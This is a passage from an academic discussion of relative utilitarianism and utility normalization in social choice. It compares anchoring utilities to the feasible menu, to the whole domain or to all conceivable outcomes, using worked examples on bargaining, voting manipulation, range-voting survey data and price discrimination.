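The cure wins only in the last row. If the domain leaves out the death of just one of the four, that child's scale runs from 1,000 toys to 1,001, and losing a toy counts as much as the fifth child's life. The example shows that options not on the menu can carry vital information, but that giving up IIA helps only if the domain contains the right options for everyone.

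Pearce also gives a general argument about a sympathetic observer who has consistent beliefs about what each option would be like for each person, treats people symmetrically, and respects their unanimous preferences. By Arrow's theorem, such an observer cannot satisfy IIA, so the information that IIA excludes is always useful to her. Pearce concludes that it would be irrational for her to satisfy the condition. But he states IIA in its binary form and never varies the menu. His argument therefore shows only that the observer must look beyond the two options in dispute, which a planner who normalizes over the menu also does. The children's case is better evidence for looking beyond the menu.

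The economist Piotr Dworczak suggested the biblical judgement of Solomon to Pearce as a further example. Two women claim the same baby, and both prefer keeping it to giving it up. Solomon adds a third option, cutting the baby in half. Only their preferences about this option tell the women apart, because one would rather give the baby up than see it cut in half and the other would not.

### What speaks for IIA

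Arrow defended IIA with the case of a candidate who dies after voters hand in their rankings. He thought the officials should cross the dead candidate's name off every list and work out the result from the remaining names. Normalizing over the menu follows this procedure. If candidate d dies, the planner recalculates without d and switches from c to b.

Pearce replies that the dead candidate has become irrelevant as a candidate, but that the votes about him still give information about the voters. If the winner has died, those votes can help to pick the best survivor, and if a loser has died, the winner should stay the same. Arrow's example supports IIA less than it first appears to, because much of its appeal seems to come from the idea that a loser's death should not change the winner. That idea is menu independence, which crossing out the name and recalculating can violate, as the switch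 from c to b shows.

A better defence concerns the quality of the information. In a passage that Pearce quotes, Sen warns against judging the strength of a preference for x over y by the number of options ranked between them, because a small interval may happen to contain many options and a large one none. With vNM utilities, the number of options in between makes no difference. But whether a domain contains an extreme option may be just as accidental, and in the children's case a single missing option reverses the verdict.

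IIA also looks more reasonable if the planner has another way of comparing people. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, separates Arrow's condition from a milder one, under which the ranking of x and y may depend only on how well off each person is under x and y. Classical utilitarianism satisfies the milder condition. A planner who knows, on a common scale, what a toy and a life are worth to each child will choose the cure without considering any third option. The children's case therefore counts against IIA only if the planner has no information beyond their preferences. Relative utilitarianism violates even the milder condition, but Baccelli shows that it requires just one more fact about each person, their utility range.

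Arrow himself accepted this conditional conclusion. In a passage quoted at the start of the abstract of *Relative Utilitarianism*, he argues that if comparisons between people have to come from their preferences, they must draw on further options, so IIA must be dropped. Dhillon and Mertens credit the passage to page 112 of his book *Social Choice and Individual Values*, although the Econometric Society's page for the article prints it without his name. Baccelli cites a section of the book's second edition (1963) as Arrow's fullest treatment of the subject.

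The abstract of the best-known defence of relative utilitarianism opens by quoting Arrow, a critic of the rule, who was not endorsing it there. He says that other options must count, but not which ones, so they could be on the menu or off it.

Like Arrow, the economist Paul Samuelson changed his position. Pearce recounts that Samuelson refused to give up IIA in 1967 but conceded in 1987 that some of his own constructions violated it.

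### The last apple and the case for menu independence

In Sen's example against menu independence, a polite guest takes nothing from a fruit basket when only one apple is left, but takes an apple when there are two. Adding a second apple reverses the guest's ranking of taking an apple and taking nothing, though both options were already available. Peitler and Schlag suggest that our sense of what is fair between people may likewise depend on what is feasible.

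Defenders of menu independence can reply that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different options, so no preference has reversed. But if every change in the menu turns the old options into new ones, menu independence no longer rules anything out.

The example has a more serious problem as an argument for normalizing over the menu. Suppose everyone finds the second apple just as good as the first. It is then comparable to the existing options, so under Peitler and Schlag's weakened condition, adding it must not change the planner's ranking. Adding it also has no effect on menu normalization. Even if the example persuades a reader to give up menu independence, the reader still has no reason to adopt the rule Peitler and Schlag propose instead.

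That rule is better suited to bargaining. Peitler and Schlag argue that a fair compromise gives each party a share of what they can achieve together, so a change in what is possible may change what each can fairly claim. They also recommend the rule when the planner knows nothing about people's preferences over options outside the menu.

For public policy, they recommend keeping menu independence and normalizing over the domain. Governments often decide on one proposal at a time, and menu independence keeps successive decisions consistent with a single ranking. Normalizing over the menu turns each yes-or-no decision into a majority vote, and a series of majority votes can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

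Peitler and Schlag advise planners to choose only between these two rules, because a planner who could tailor the set of options to each case could justify almost any decision. Their advice still leaves some of that freedom. When a town's neighbourhoods negotiate over a shared budget, they are both bargaining and making policy, so whoever decides which description applies also decides whether unavailable options count.

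## Using only the feasible options

Setting 0 and 1 at each person's worst and best feasible options is easiest to defend in bargaining. When two people have to agree on how to share what they can produce together, an outcome that neither can bring about seems irrelevant to what each may fairly ask for. The rule is harder to defend when a group makes many decisions, because someone has to settle how to divide up those decisions and who may add options.

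### A share of what is possible

Menu anchoring measures each person's gain against the most that person could gain from the feasible options. If Ann gets 6 out of a possible 10 and Ben gets 3 out of a possible 5, the rule treats them as having done equally well. Neither can change the weights by citing infeasible disasters or windfalls. Peitler and Schlag, whose theorem singles out this rule, add that a fair compromise must disregard options that people would never agree to.

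The rule also needs less information. The planner only has to find out how people rank lotteries over the feasible options, while normalizing over the whole domain also requires asking about outcomes people may never have thought about, and the answers can change everyone's weight. Some domains also have no best option. If the options are sums of money and a person's utility keeps rising with the amount, the scale has no top until somebody sets a limit, whereas a menu of three budgets has a best and a worst option for everyone.

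Bargaining theory has long ignored infeasible options, though its usual notation leaves this assumption implicit. John Nash's 1950 theory describes a negotiation only by the utilities that the parties can reach, so it leaves out preferences about anything else. When de Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, restated the theory in terms of goods and lotteries, Nash's result required the extra condition that preferences over infeasible options must not matter.

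### The bargaining rule

In Peitler and Schlag's bargaining rule, an option drops off the menu if anyone finds it worse than having no agreement, because that person would refuse it. Having no agreement is then the worst remaining outcome for everyone, so it gets the value 0. Each person's best acceptable option gets 1, and an arbitrator picks the option with the largest total:

total for x = sum over people of (u(x) − u(no agreement)) / (u(best acceptable option) − u(no agreement))

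If Ann gets 0 without an agreement, an option worth −30 to her cannot affect this total. Peitler and Schlag contrast their rule with a similar one that Cao studied in 1982, which takes each person's best from all feasible options. Under Cao's rule, an option that is very good for Ann still widens her range, even if it is so bad for Ben that he would never accept it.

A fair share in this sense can be unequal. Suppose Ann and Ben can divide 100 coins and get nothing if they disagree. If each person's utility is proportional to the number of coins they get, every division has a total normalized utility of 1, so the menu rule ranks an even split and all 100 coins for Ann as equally good. The two best-known bargaining solutions both give an even split. Nash's solution maximizes the product of the two gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both people the same fraction of their largest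 possible gain. If Ben's utility is instead the square root of his number of coins, he gets 25 coins under the menu rule, about 33 under Nash's solution, and about 38 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

Peitler and Schlag reject both solutions as inconsistent. An arbitrator who follows either one must prefer a coin toss for all 100 coins to giving Ann everything, and also to giving Ben everything. Under the vNM axioms, the value of a lottery is the average of the values of its outcomes, so the coin toss cannot be better than both. Anyone who wants the arbitrator to care how evenly the gains are spread will give up the vNM axioms instead. Measuring gains as a share of what is possible does not settle this dispute, since the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution uses the same two anchors for each person. The idea of such a share supports the choice of anchors more than it supports adding up the results.

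### Two options at a time

Because menu anchoring amounts to majority voting when only two options are available, a group that settles a three-way question by pairs can go round in a circle. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo have these utilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Cleo | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Normalized total, all three on the menu | 1.2 | **1.9** | 1.1 |

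B wins easily when all three options are available. When only A and B are available, A wins 2 to 1 because Ann and Cleo prefer it. In the other pairs, B beats C because Ann and Ben prefer it, and C beats A because Ben and Cleo prefer it.

The order of the decisions therefore determines the outcome. If the group compares A with B and then the winner with C, it chooses C, which has the lowest total of the three. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with A and C leads to B. A group that could always reopen the question would pay a small fee to switch from A to C, another to switch from C to B, and a third to return to A. Everyone would then be worse off than if they had stayed with A.

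Peitler and Schlag require the planner's ranking to obey the vNM axioms on each menu separately, so none of this contradicts their requirement. Consistency within one menu may be enough for a single negotiation, but not for a board that takes proposals one by one.

### Splitting and bundling decisions

Even without a cycle, the outcome can depend on whether the group makes two choices together or separately. Suppose Ann and Ben face two choices. In the first, option p gives Ann a utility of 10 and option q gives Ben 1. In the second, option r gives Ann 1 and option s gives Ben 10. All other utilities are 0, and each person's utilities from the two choices add up.

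Each choice is a tie when taken separately. In the first, Ann's normalized utilities are 1 for p and 0 for q, and Ben's are the reverse, so each option totals 1. The same happens with r and s. If coin tosses break the ties, the group gets q and r a quarter of the time. Ann and Ben then get 1 each, although p and s would have given them 10 each.

Taken together, the two choices form a menu of four combinations:

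| | p and r | p and s | q and r | q and s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 11 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben's utility | 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Normalized total | 1 | **1.82** | 0.18 | 1 |

Now p and s win. Bundling helps because it lets the planner compare each person's stake in one choice with their stake in the other. Ann's and Ben's units are arbitrary, so their preferences don't show that her 10 is larger than his 1, but her 10 is certainly larger than her own 1 in the second choice.

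A better tie-breaking rule would not fix the separate decisions without changing the method. In *Utilitarianism without individual utilities*, Marchant considers all rules that add up vNM utilities while treating people alike and options alike. A condition about two people distinguishes relative utilitarianism from the other rules. If each person's best option is the other's worst, as with p and q, the rule must choose both options or neither.

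The loss does not depend on ties either. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo vote on three projects, each of which raises two people's utility by 1 and lowers the third's by 5, with a different loser each time. Every project passes by 2 to 1, and everyone ends up with 1 + 1 − 5 = −3. Over the eight combinations of projects, each person's utility ranges from −5 to 2. When utilities are normalized over that range, rejecting all three projects gives each person 5/7, for a total of about 2.14, the highest of the eight. Carrying out all three gives a total of only 0.86. Each separate vote respects the strong Pareto condition, but together the votes produce an outcome that everyone finds worse than doing nothing.

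Bargaining theorists have met the same difficulty. *Multiple-issue bargaining and axiomatic solutions* (1997) compares four procedures for settling several issues and proves that the utilitarian solution with equal weights is the only efficient and symmetric solution that gives the same result under all four. Adding up the raw utilities picks p and s whether the choices are made together or separately, but it makes sense only if Ann's and Ben's units are already comparable. Nash's solution needs no common units, but it does no better than menu anchoring in this case. If failing to agree is worth 0 to both, it settles each separate choice by an even lottery, so Ann and Ben can each expect 5.5 instead of 10.

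### Adding options to weaken a rival

Anyone who may add options to the menu can change the weights. In the earlier example, a, b and c are worth 10, 6 and 0 to Ann and 0, 3 and 5 to Ben, and b wins. Ben prefers c, and he can get it by proposing any feasible option worth less than −5 to Ann. The group will not adopt the new option as long as Ben likes it no better than c. It scores 0 with Ann, so its total is at most 1, while c's total is above 1 because c scores 1 with Ben and more than 0 with Ann.

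If Ben's proposal is worth −30 to Ann, she can respond with one worth −15 to him, which makes option b win again, or one worth less than −25 to him, which makes option a win. Ben can then look for an option that is still worse for Ann, and neither has a reason to stop while worse feasible options remain. Ann could also protect herself by lying, because the rule rewards people for hiding how badly a proposal would hurt them. If she claims that Ben's proposal is no worse for her than c, her range stays at 10 and b wins.

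Dropping every option that someone finds worse than no agreement blocks this tactic, but Ben can get a similar effect by proposing a deal that is very good for Ann. Suppose no agreement is worth 0 to both and there are two possible deals, y, worth 6 to Ann and 3 to Ben, and z, worth 2 to Ann and 5 to Ben. After normalization, y wins by 1.6 to 1.33. Ben now proposes a third deal, worth 20 to Ann and 0 to himself, so it isn't dropped. Ann's range grows from 6 to 20, and the totals become 0.9 for y, 1.1 for z and 1 for the new deal, so the winner is now z, the deal Ann likes least. Any party that draws up the list of options can do the same, including an AI that generates its own.

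Computer scientists call this kind of interference with an election "control". Menton (2010), in *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control*, studied it for range voting, in which voters score every candidate and the highest total wins. In Menton's normalized version, the count first stretches each ballot so that the voter's favourite among the candidates who are running gets the maximum and the least favourite gets 0. With scores from 0 to 2, fifteen voters might vote as follows:

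| Candidate | Score from each of the first 7 voters | Score from each of the next 4 | Score from each of the last 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 0 | **14** |
| b | 0 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

If c withdraws, b becomes the favourite of the last four voters, their scores for b rise from 1 to 2 in the count, and b wins by 16 to 14. Conversely, if only a and b are running, supporters of a can win the election by persuading c to stand, although c will come last.

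With unstretched scores, adding candidates can never turn a losing candidate into the winner, because it doesn't change the existing totals. Under normalization it can, but Menton proves that finding out whether a suitable set of additions exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Menton counts this difficulty as a defence, but it offers little protection in a small group, where an organizer with ten possible additions has only 1,024 combinations to check. Ben can also make up an option to suit his purpose, whereas Menton's organizers have to choose from a given pool of candidates.

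### Do voters rescale their scores?

Ordinary range voting does not rescale ballots, so the effect of changing the option set depends on how voters score the candidates. Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, treats range voting and the zero-one rule as the same. They coincide if every voter gives the top score to the best candidate running and the bottom score to the worst. Menton thinks rational voters would do this because it gives their ballots the most influence. But voters may instead grade candidates against a standard that doesn't depend on who is running, in which case adding a candidate doesn't change the other candidates' totals.

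*Election by Majority Judgment* similarly distinguishes satisfaction from merit. In 2002, many left-wing French voters who detested Jacques Chirac were delighted to see him crush the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen. Their satisfaction depended on who Chirac's opponent was, but a grade for his merits need not depend on that.

In *Comparing Voting Methods*, Igersheim, Durand and colleagues (2022) varied the list of candidates in a survey that ran from 3 November 2016 to the US presidential election on 8 November. They asked 2,347 people to grade candidates from 0 to 5. A randomly chosen 1,159 saw four candidates, and the other 1,188 saw nine, including Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz. Respondents also cast approval votes, ticking as many candidates as they liked.

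| | Average grade, 4 names | Average grade, 9 names | Approval, 4 names | Approval, 9 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 2.33 | 2.32 | 50% | 40% |
| Trump | 1.89 | 2.00 | 42% | 34% |
| Johnson | 1.59 | 1.50 | 21% | 12% |
| Stein | 1.30 | 1.21 | 12% | 5% |

All four candidates received fewer approvals when the list was longer, but their grades changed by no more than chance could explain. The grades also suggest that many respondents didn't use the whole scale. With four names, only 15% of the grades were 5s, or about 0.6 per respondent, so at least about 40% of respondents gave nobody the top grade.

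Stable averages could still hide some rescaling, because a new favourite lowers a voter's stretched scores for the old candidates and a new bottom candidate raises them. People who saw four names also knew about Sanders and Cruz and may have had them in mind. Igersheim and colleagues separately asked how much respondents wanted each candidate to be elected, regardless of the candidate's chances, and here the list seems to have affected the answers, at least for minor candidates. Johnson averaged 1.30 with the short list and 1.07 with the long one, and Stein's average fell from 1.03 to 0.78. Both drops are more than three times their standard error.

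Respondents also exaggerated a little when voting. Sanders's average grade was 0.37 points higher on the range ballots than in the honest assessments, and Cruz's was 0.40 points higher. These increases were less than half of what using the whole scale would have required.

A field experiment by Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues during the first round of the 2012 French presidential election gives another reason to doubt that voters stretch their scores automatically. Two of its scales, −1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 2, differed only in their labels, yet voters used them differently, partly because the possibility of a negative grade affected some candidates more than others. Voters who always placed their worst candidate at the bottom and their best at the top would have used both scales the same way.

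Ordinary range voting thus seems less sensitive to the menu than menu normalization, but only because many voters do not normalize. If officials rescaled each ballot to the full range afterwards, the reversals in Menton's example would return. According to Lehtinen, few theorists expect range voting to find the option with the highest total utility, because voters can manipulate it so easily. Lehtinen's own models suggest that strategic voting usually helps to find that option under the common voting rules, since it lets people express how much they care. Those models take the list of options as given, so they do not show how much whoever writes the list can influence the result.

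### Fixing the menu or enlarging it

One response to manipulation is to close the list of options before anyone knows the others' preferences, and to keep the anchors even if some options later become unavailable. Late proposals then bring no advantage, though whoever draws up the list keeps some power. However, the result no longer depends only on the feasible options. If option d, worth −30 to Ann, is on the closed list and then becomes unavailable, the group still chooses c. Ann's utility for an option that nobody can choose decides the result, which violates IIA and is what menu anchoring was supposed to avoid.

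The reply to the bundling problem is to normalize over whole plans, as Peitler and Schlag do when they apply menu anchoring to saving. They treat one person's successive selves as the people whose preferences count, and their menu contains every way of spreading an initial endowment over all periods.

A planner does not have to list every plan, even though 20 yes-or-no decisions can produce more than a million. If utilities add across decisions and every combination of decisions is feasible, a person's range over plans is the sum of that person's ranges in the separate decisions. In the example with p, q, r and s, this is 10 + 1 = 11 for both Ann and Ben. The planner can then take each decision separately and give both people a weight of 1/11. In the first choice p beats q by 10/11 to 1/11, and in the second s beats r by the same margin.

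The group has to keep these weights until the plan is complete. If it chooses p and then renormalizes over r and s, those two options tie again, and Ben may lose the gain meant to make up for his loss in the first choice.

The group also has to choose which decisions to include in the plan. Suppose a third decision could give Ann 100 and makes no difference to Ben. Her range over plans grows to 111, while his stays at 11. In the first decision, p now scores 10/111, or about 0.0901, and q scores 1/11, or about 0.0909, so q wins. Ann loses p because she has a lot to gain from the third decision, even though nobody disputes it. The group could avoid choosing which decisions to include only if the plan covered every decision it will ever face, and the menu of plans would then be nearly as large as the whole domain.

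## Using all conceivable outcomes

Normalizing over all conceivable outcomes assigns each person 0 for the worst thing that could happen to them and 1 for the best. These outcomes come from one universal set, and the planner applies the resulting weights to every menu. A plan that covered every decision a group will ever face would contain almost the whole set. Dhillon and Mertens derived this normalization rule, and Peitler and Schlag recommend it for public policy.

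### Weights that stay the same

The main gain is that the weights are fixed, so two options keep their order whatever else is available. When Ann, Ben and Cleo compared A, B and C in pairs, their votes formed a cycle. If the universal set consists of those three options, B beats both of the others, whichever pair the group compares first. Ben can no longer weaken Ann's influence by proposing something dreadful, because a possible outcome belongs to the set whether or not anyone proposes it. If people's utilities add up across decisions, departments that use the same weights can also decide different questions separately.

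This stability lasts only as long as the set stays the same. Dhillon (1998), in *Extended Pareto rules and relative utilitarianism*, states the main theorem for a fixed set of alternatives, and the axioms don't specify what belongs in it. Peitler and Schlag also take their domain as given. A set of all conceivable outcomes is harder to abuse than one tailored to each case, since it has to contain everything possible and stay the same for every menu, but a planner still has to decide what "possible" means.

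### What counts as conceivable

The set could contain every outcome this society can bring about, every outcome the laws of nature allow, or every outcome that involves no contradiction. To see how much the choice matters, suppose that options a, b and c are worth 10, 6 and 0 to Ann and 0, 3 and 5 to Ben. Suppose also that the worst their society could do to them is worth −10 to Ann and −5 to Ben, and that the best it can offer is a for Ann and c for Ben. A healthy life of 150 years, which no society can yet provide, would be worth 20 to Ann and 25 to Ben. An everlasting life, which at least involves no contradiction, would be worth 890 to Ann and 85 to Ben.

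| What the set contains | Ann's range | Ben's range | Total for a | Total for b | Total for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes open to this society | 20 | 10 | 1.50 | **1.60** | 1.50 |
| Also a healthy life of 150 years | 30 | 30 | **0.83** | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Also an everlasting life | 900 | 90 | 0.08 | 0.11 | **0.12** |

Each of the three options wins once, although none of them has anything to do with living longer.

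None of the three readings is easy to apply. The options open to a society change with its wealth, technology and laws, so the weights change over the decades, and two countries whose citizens have the same preferences can have different weights. The set of physically possible outcomes is fixed, but our knowledge of what it contains changes. If biologists proved that nobody could live to 150 in good health, a planner who had relied on physical possibility would have to switch from a to b. Logical possibility is the most stable reading, but nobody can survey everything it covers, and such a set may have no best or worst member.

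Daniel Hausman's *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995) uses a narrower set, with each person's scale covering everything that person has conceived. Hausman is examining the theory that people are well off to the extent that the world is as they prefer it to be. If two people are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any preference satisfied, so on this theory neither can be worse off than the other. The same reasoning makes people at the top equally well off, and it doesn't rely on any premise about fairness. Weintraub replies in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note* that Hausman's arguments for this way of comparing people fail.

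Hausman concedes that people who are good at imagining bliss come out worse off, and people who are good at imagining misery come out better off. He blames the theory of well-being for this, not the method of comparison. In a sum of normalized utilities, however, both kinds of imagination reduce a person's weight. When Ann's scale runs from 0 to 10, her normalized utility for option b is 0.6. It falls to 0.12 if she can imagine a bliss worth 50, and rises to 0.93 if she can instead imagine a misery worth −50. But her preference for b over c shrinks in both cases, from 0.6 to 0.12 with the bliss and to 0.1 with the misery.

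Using the same set of outcomes for everyone removes this penalty for imagining more extreme outcomes. But the planner then has to ask Ben about the worst outcomes Ann can imagine as well as his own, and he may have no settled view of hers.

### Goods that nobody can have

Some of the best conceivable outcomes probably involve things that don't exist yet. Fleurbaey and Tadenuma (2005), in *Do Irrelevant Commodities Matter?*, point out that we can't take account of goods nobody has invented, just as we don't know what people in the 17th century would have thought of mobile phones. If an unknown good would be someone's best outcome, the planner can't work out that person's range. Once someone invents the good, it will widen some people's ranges more than others' and so change the weights in decisions that don't involve it.

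The planner could count goods that are known but unavailable, though perhaps shouldn't. Fleurbaey and Tadenuma think it makes little sense to use people's tastes for such goods when dividing the available ones. They quote a case of Arrow's in which everyone accepts a division that gives wine-lovers more wine and less bread than abstainers. Then all the wine is destroyed. Arrow asks whether the wine-lovers now deserve more than an equal share of the bread, and answers that "desires in conflict with reality are not entitled to consideration".

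Normalizing over a universal set treats the wine-lovers worse than Arrow would. Suppose there are 100 loaves and some wine to divide between one abstainer and one wine-lover. Each person's utility from bread is the square root of their number of loaves, and the wine-lover gets another 10 from having all the wine. Getting everything is worth 10 to the abstainer and 20 to the wine-lover, and getting nothing is worth 0 to both, so their weights are 1/10 and 1/20. The weighted total is highest when the abstainer gets 80 loaves and the wine-lover gets 20 loaves and all the wine. If the wine is destroyed but remains in the universal set, the weights stay the same, so the wine-lover still gets only 20 loaves, now without wine. Normalizing over the remaining divisions of the bread would give each of them 50 loaves.

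Fleurbaey and Tadenuma formulate a condition for ignoring unavailable goods: the ranking of two allocations that contain none of a certain good may not depend on anyone's preferences about that good. In most ordinary economies, this condition leads to dictatorship if the planner also has a single ranking of all allocations and respects unanimous preferences. This happens even though the condition is much weaker than binary IIA, since the planner can still use all preferences about the goods that are available.

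They show why with Robinson and Friday, who may have bread or wine. Suppose the planner would rather give Robinson 8 loaves and Friday 5 than give them 10 and 1. It could be that both men would rather have 8 and 5 bottles of wine than 8 and 5 loaves, and that both would rather have 10 and 1 loaves than 10 and 1 bottles. The planner must then rank these four allocations as follows, from best to worst:

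- 8 bottles for Robinson and 5 for Friday, because both men prefer this to the next allocation
- 8 loaves for Robinson and 5 for Friday, by the planner's original judgement
- 10 loaves for Robinson and 1 for Friday, because both men prefer this to the last allocation
- 10 bottles for Robinson and 1 for Friday

So giving Robinson 8 bottles and Friday 5 ranks above giving Robinson 10 and Friday 1. Neither allocation contains bread, so this ranking must hold whatever the two men think of bread. The same construction works for any two divisions of the wine, so the one Friday prefers always ranks higher, however little he gains and however much Robinson loses.

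The proof uses rankings of goods without lotteries, so it doesn't automatically carry over to vNM utilities. But it suggests that a planner who wants one ranking for all occasions can't just delete unavailable goods from the comparison. Normalizing over the available goods avoids the problem only because the weights change when the wine becomes available again, and a universal set is meant to prevent such changes.

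Fleurbaey and Tadenuma propose avoiding their dictatorship result by describing outcomes in terms of what Amartya Sen calls functionings, the things a person can be or do, such as being well nourished. The result holds when there are goods that everyone could do without if they had enough of the other goods. This is true of most particular products, such as apple fritters, but less plausible for functionings. A universal set of functionings would also be easier to draw up than a list of all future products. People in the 17th century had no opinion about mobile phones, but they could have said how much speaking to a distant relative mattered to them. The planner would still have to decide how far each functioning could go, for example whether good health includes living to 150.

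### When extremes crowd out ordinary choices

A universal set includes terrible outcomes, such as decades of torture. Suppose Ann rates that outcome at −10,000. Her range becomes 10,010, so her preference for b over c now counts for 6/10,010, or about 0.0006. If Ben's range is still 5, his opposite preference counts for 0.4. It would take 668 people with Ann's preferences to outweigh Ben.

A set that contains torture for Ann should also contain torture for Ben. If he rates his own torture at −5,000, her range is again twice his and b wins, though its lead over c is only 0.0002. If he rates it at −2,000, her range is about five times his and c wins. Ann's ordinary options account for a thousandth of her range, so her weight depends almost entirely on how she rates an outcome that isn't actually available.

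Those feelings are hard to measure. A rating of −10,000 means that Ann would accept up to a 1 in 1,001 risk of torture for a chance at a instead of the certainty of c. If she would accept only half that risk, her range would be 20,020 and her weight would halve. Few people could say confidently which of the two risks they would accept. Someone who understood the method would also have a reason to overstate the risk they would accept, because doubling it doubles their weight.

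### Equality over whole lives

Defenders can answer that Ann gets the kind of equality the method is meant to provide. As Börgers and Choo describe it, a relative utilitarian planner values shifting one percentage point of probability from Ann's worst outcome to her best as much as doing the same for Ben. On this view, Ann has little influence over ordinary choices because so much of her influence goes to preventing torture. Karni and Weymark, who treat everyone as having the same capacity for well-being, accept that their scale would probably not match an objective measure of well-being, if one existed. They suggest that such a measure might be less attractive as a basis for policy because it would count differences in people's capacities.

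This answer works better if the outcomes are whole lives rather than single events, because compression is much milder when the set includes a lifetime of ordinary stakes along with the extreme ones. Suppose a life contains 1,000 choices like the one among a, b and c, and utilities add up across them. Ann's ordinary lives then range from 0 to 10,000 and Ben's from 0 to 5,000. If Ann's worst life also includes the torture, her range is 20,000. Her preference for b over c in one choice then counts for 0.0003 against Ben's 0.0004, so two people like Ann outweigh one Ben, compared with the 668 needed before.

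Ann's large say over torture helps her only if the planner makes a decision that affects whether she is tortured. If the planner never does, the answer fails in the same example. Her range is four times Ben's, so c wins all 1,000 choices. Ben gets 5,000, his best possible life, and Ann gets 0, the worst life she can have without torture. Her normalized utility is still 0.5, halfway up her scale, because she was not tortured.

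Equal weight over whole possible lives is therefore a convincing form of equality when the planner's decisions can cause or prevent the extremes, as they may in war or medicine. It is much less convincing when an outcome the planner can neither cause nor prevent widens someone's range. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, argues that evidence alone can't settle how to compare people's felt utility, but that we can do so by giving certain states of affairs a normative significance. Someone defending a universal set likewise needs a reason to give the best and worst conceivable outcomes that significance. Even then, equal ranges can hide unequal stakes. A reader commenting on a summary of Hausman's article objected that a bacterium's rise from its worst state to its best would count as much as a human's.

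### A case with natural limits

Peitler and Schlag avoid most of these difficulties in an example about prices, where the set of possible outcomes has a fairly clear boundary. A monopolist sells one product to two groups of buyers it can tell apart. At a price of p dollars, the price-sensitive group buys 2,000 − 50p units and the other group buys 7,000 − 100p. Production costs nothing. If the firm is free to set separate prices, it charges the price-sensitive group $20 and the other group $35. If the law requires a uniform price, it charges everyone $30.

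Economists usually judge such a law by consumer surplus, the amount buyers would have been willing to pay beyond what they paid. Peitler and Schlag object that the result can depend on which good is used to measure the surplus. Suppose we can give one person a loaf, which she values at three coins, or give another person two coins, which he values at two loaves each. The loaf is worth more if we measure in coins (3 against 2), but the two coins are worth more if we measure in loaves (4 against 1).

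One proposal is to normalize over all pairs of prices from cost upward. Both groups do best when the product is free, which gives the price-sensitive group a surplus of $40,000 and the other group $245,000. Both do worst when the price is so high that nobody buys. The table assumes that the groups are the same size, and each normalized total is the sum of the normalized utilities of one member from each group.

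| | Separate prices | Uniform price |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus of the price-sensitive group | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Surplus of the other group | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| Total surplus | $71,250 | **$82,500** |
| Price-sensitive buyer, normalized over all prices | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Other buyer, normalized over all prices | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Total, normalized over all prices | **0.50** | 0.39 |
| Total, normalized over the two policies alone | 1 | 1 |

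The uniform price is better on raw surplus, separate prices are better when utilities are normalized over all prices, and the two policies tie when utilities are normalized over just those two. Under a uniform price, the other group could pay the price-sensitive buyers between $7,500 and $18,750, and both groups would be better off than under separate prices. Peitler and Schlag argue that governments rarely arrange such payments, and that the lower weight on the other group's surplus makes up for the lack of payments.

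The result also depends on group size. When the planner normalizes over all prices, the uniform price wins only if price-sensitive buyers make up less than about 29% of the total. When the planner normalizes over the two policies alone, the larger group's preferred policy wins, so the threshold is 50%.

Within this market, the planner's exact price limits matter little. Separate prices win under any price band that applies to both groups, starts between $0 and $20, and ends at $35 or more. But buyers also care about things outside this market. Suppose each group has 1,000 members, so that a price-sensitive buyer's range is $40 and another buyer's is $245. Then add outcomes in which people gain or lose money for other reasons, with the same limits for everyone. If the largest loss and the largest gain are more than about $97 apart, the uniform price wins. As that gap grows, a dollar counts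 almost equally for everyone, and the ranking approaches that of raw consumer surplus, the measure Peitler and Schlag set out to replace.

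## Lotteries and the need for bounded utility

Using all lotteries over a set of options as the anchor set gives each person the same range, and so the same weight, as using the options alone, even though just two options allow infinitely many mixtures. Having infinitely many outcomes is a harder problem, because some people's utilities may then have no finite range.

### Why lotteries leave the anchors unchanged

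A person's expected utility for a lottery is an average of utilities, and an average can't lie outside the numbers that go into it. If a lottery gives options x₁ to xₘ with probabilities p₁ to pₘ, then

p₁·u(x₁) + … + pₘ·u(xₘ) ≤ p₁·max + … + pₘ·max = max

because the probabilities add up to 1. The same reasoning shows that the average is at least min. When a, b and c are worth 10, 6 and 0 to Ann and 0, 3 and 5 to Ben, no lottery over them gives Ann more than 10 or less than 0. A lottery's normalized total is also an average of the totals of its options, so no lottery can beat b. As long as each lottery has finitely many outcomes, normalizing over all lotteries is therefore not a separate proposal. With lotteries over the menu it is the same as normalizing over the menu, and with lotteries over the domain it is the same as normalizing over the domain.

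An infinite set may have no best option even if everyone's utility stays below some limit. Suppose Ann values x extra years of life at 10x/(x + 1). One year is worth 5 to her, 9 years 9, and 99 years 9.9. Her utility keeps rising toward 10 but never reaches it, so no number of years is best. Normalization can then use the least upper bound, here 10, in place of the missing maximum, and the greatest lower bound in place of a missing minimum, as Brandl does in defining normalized utility.

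The probability reading then holds only in the limit. Ann is indifferent between one extra year for certain and a 50.5% chance of 99 extra years, or a 50.05% chance of 999. The required chance approaches 50% as the prize grows, which matches her normalized utility of 0.5 for one year.

### An infinite range means no weight

Now suppose that each extra year is worth as much to Ann as the one before, so that x years are worth x. Her utility has no upper limit, so her range is infinite and her weight, one divided by her range, is zero. If Ben's range is finite, his slightest preference outweighs any preference of Ann's. If he is indifferent between two options, the planner must be indifferent too, even when Ann strongly prefers one, which violates strong Pareto. If both people have infinite ranges, the planner is indifferent among all options.

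A utility's range is infinite if either limit is missing, so Ann's range is infinite even though her utility has a lower limit of 0. If the lower limit is missing instead, the formula for a normalized utility divides infinity by infinity, but the difference between any two options still shrinks to zero when divided by the range.

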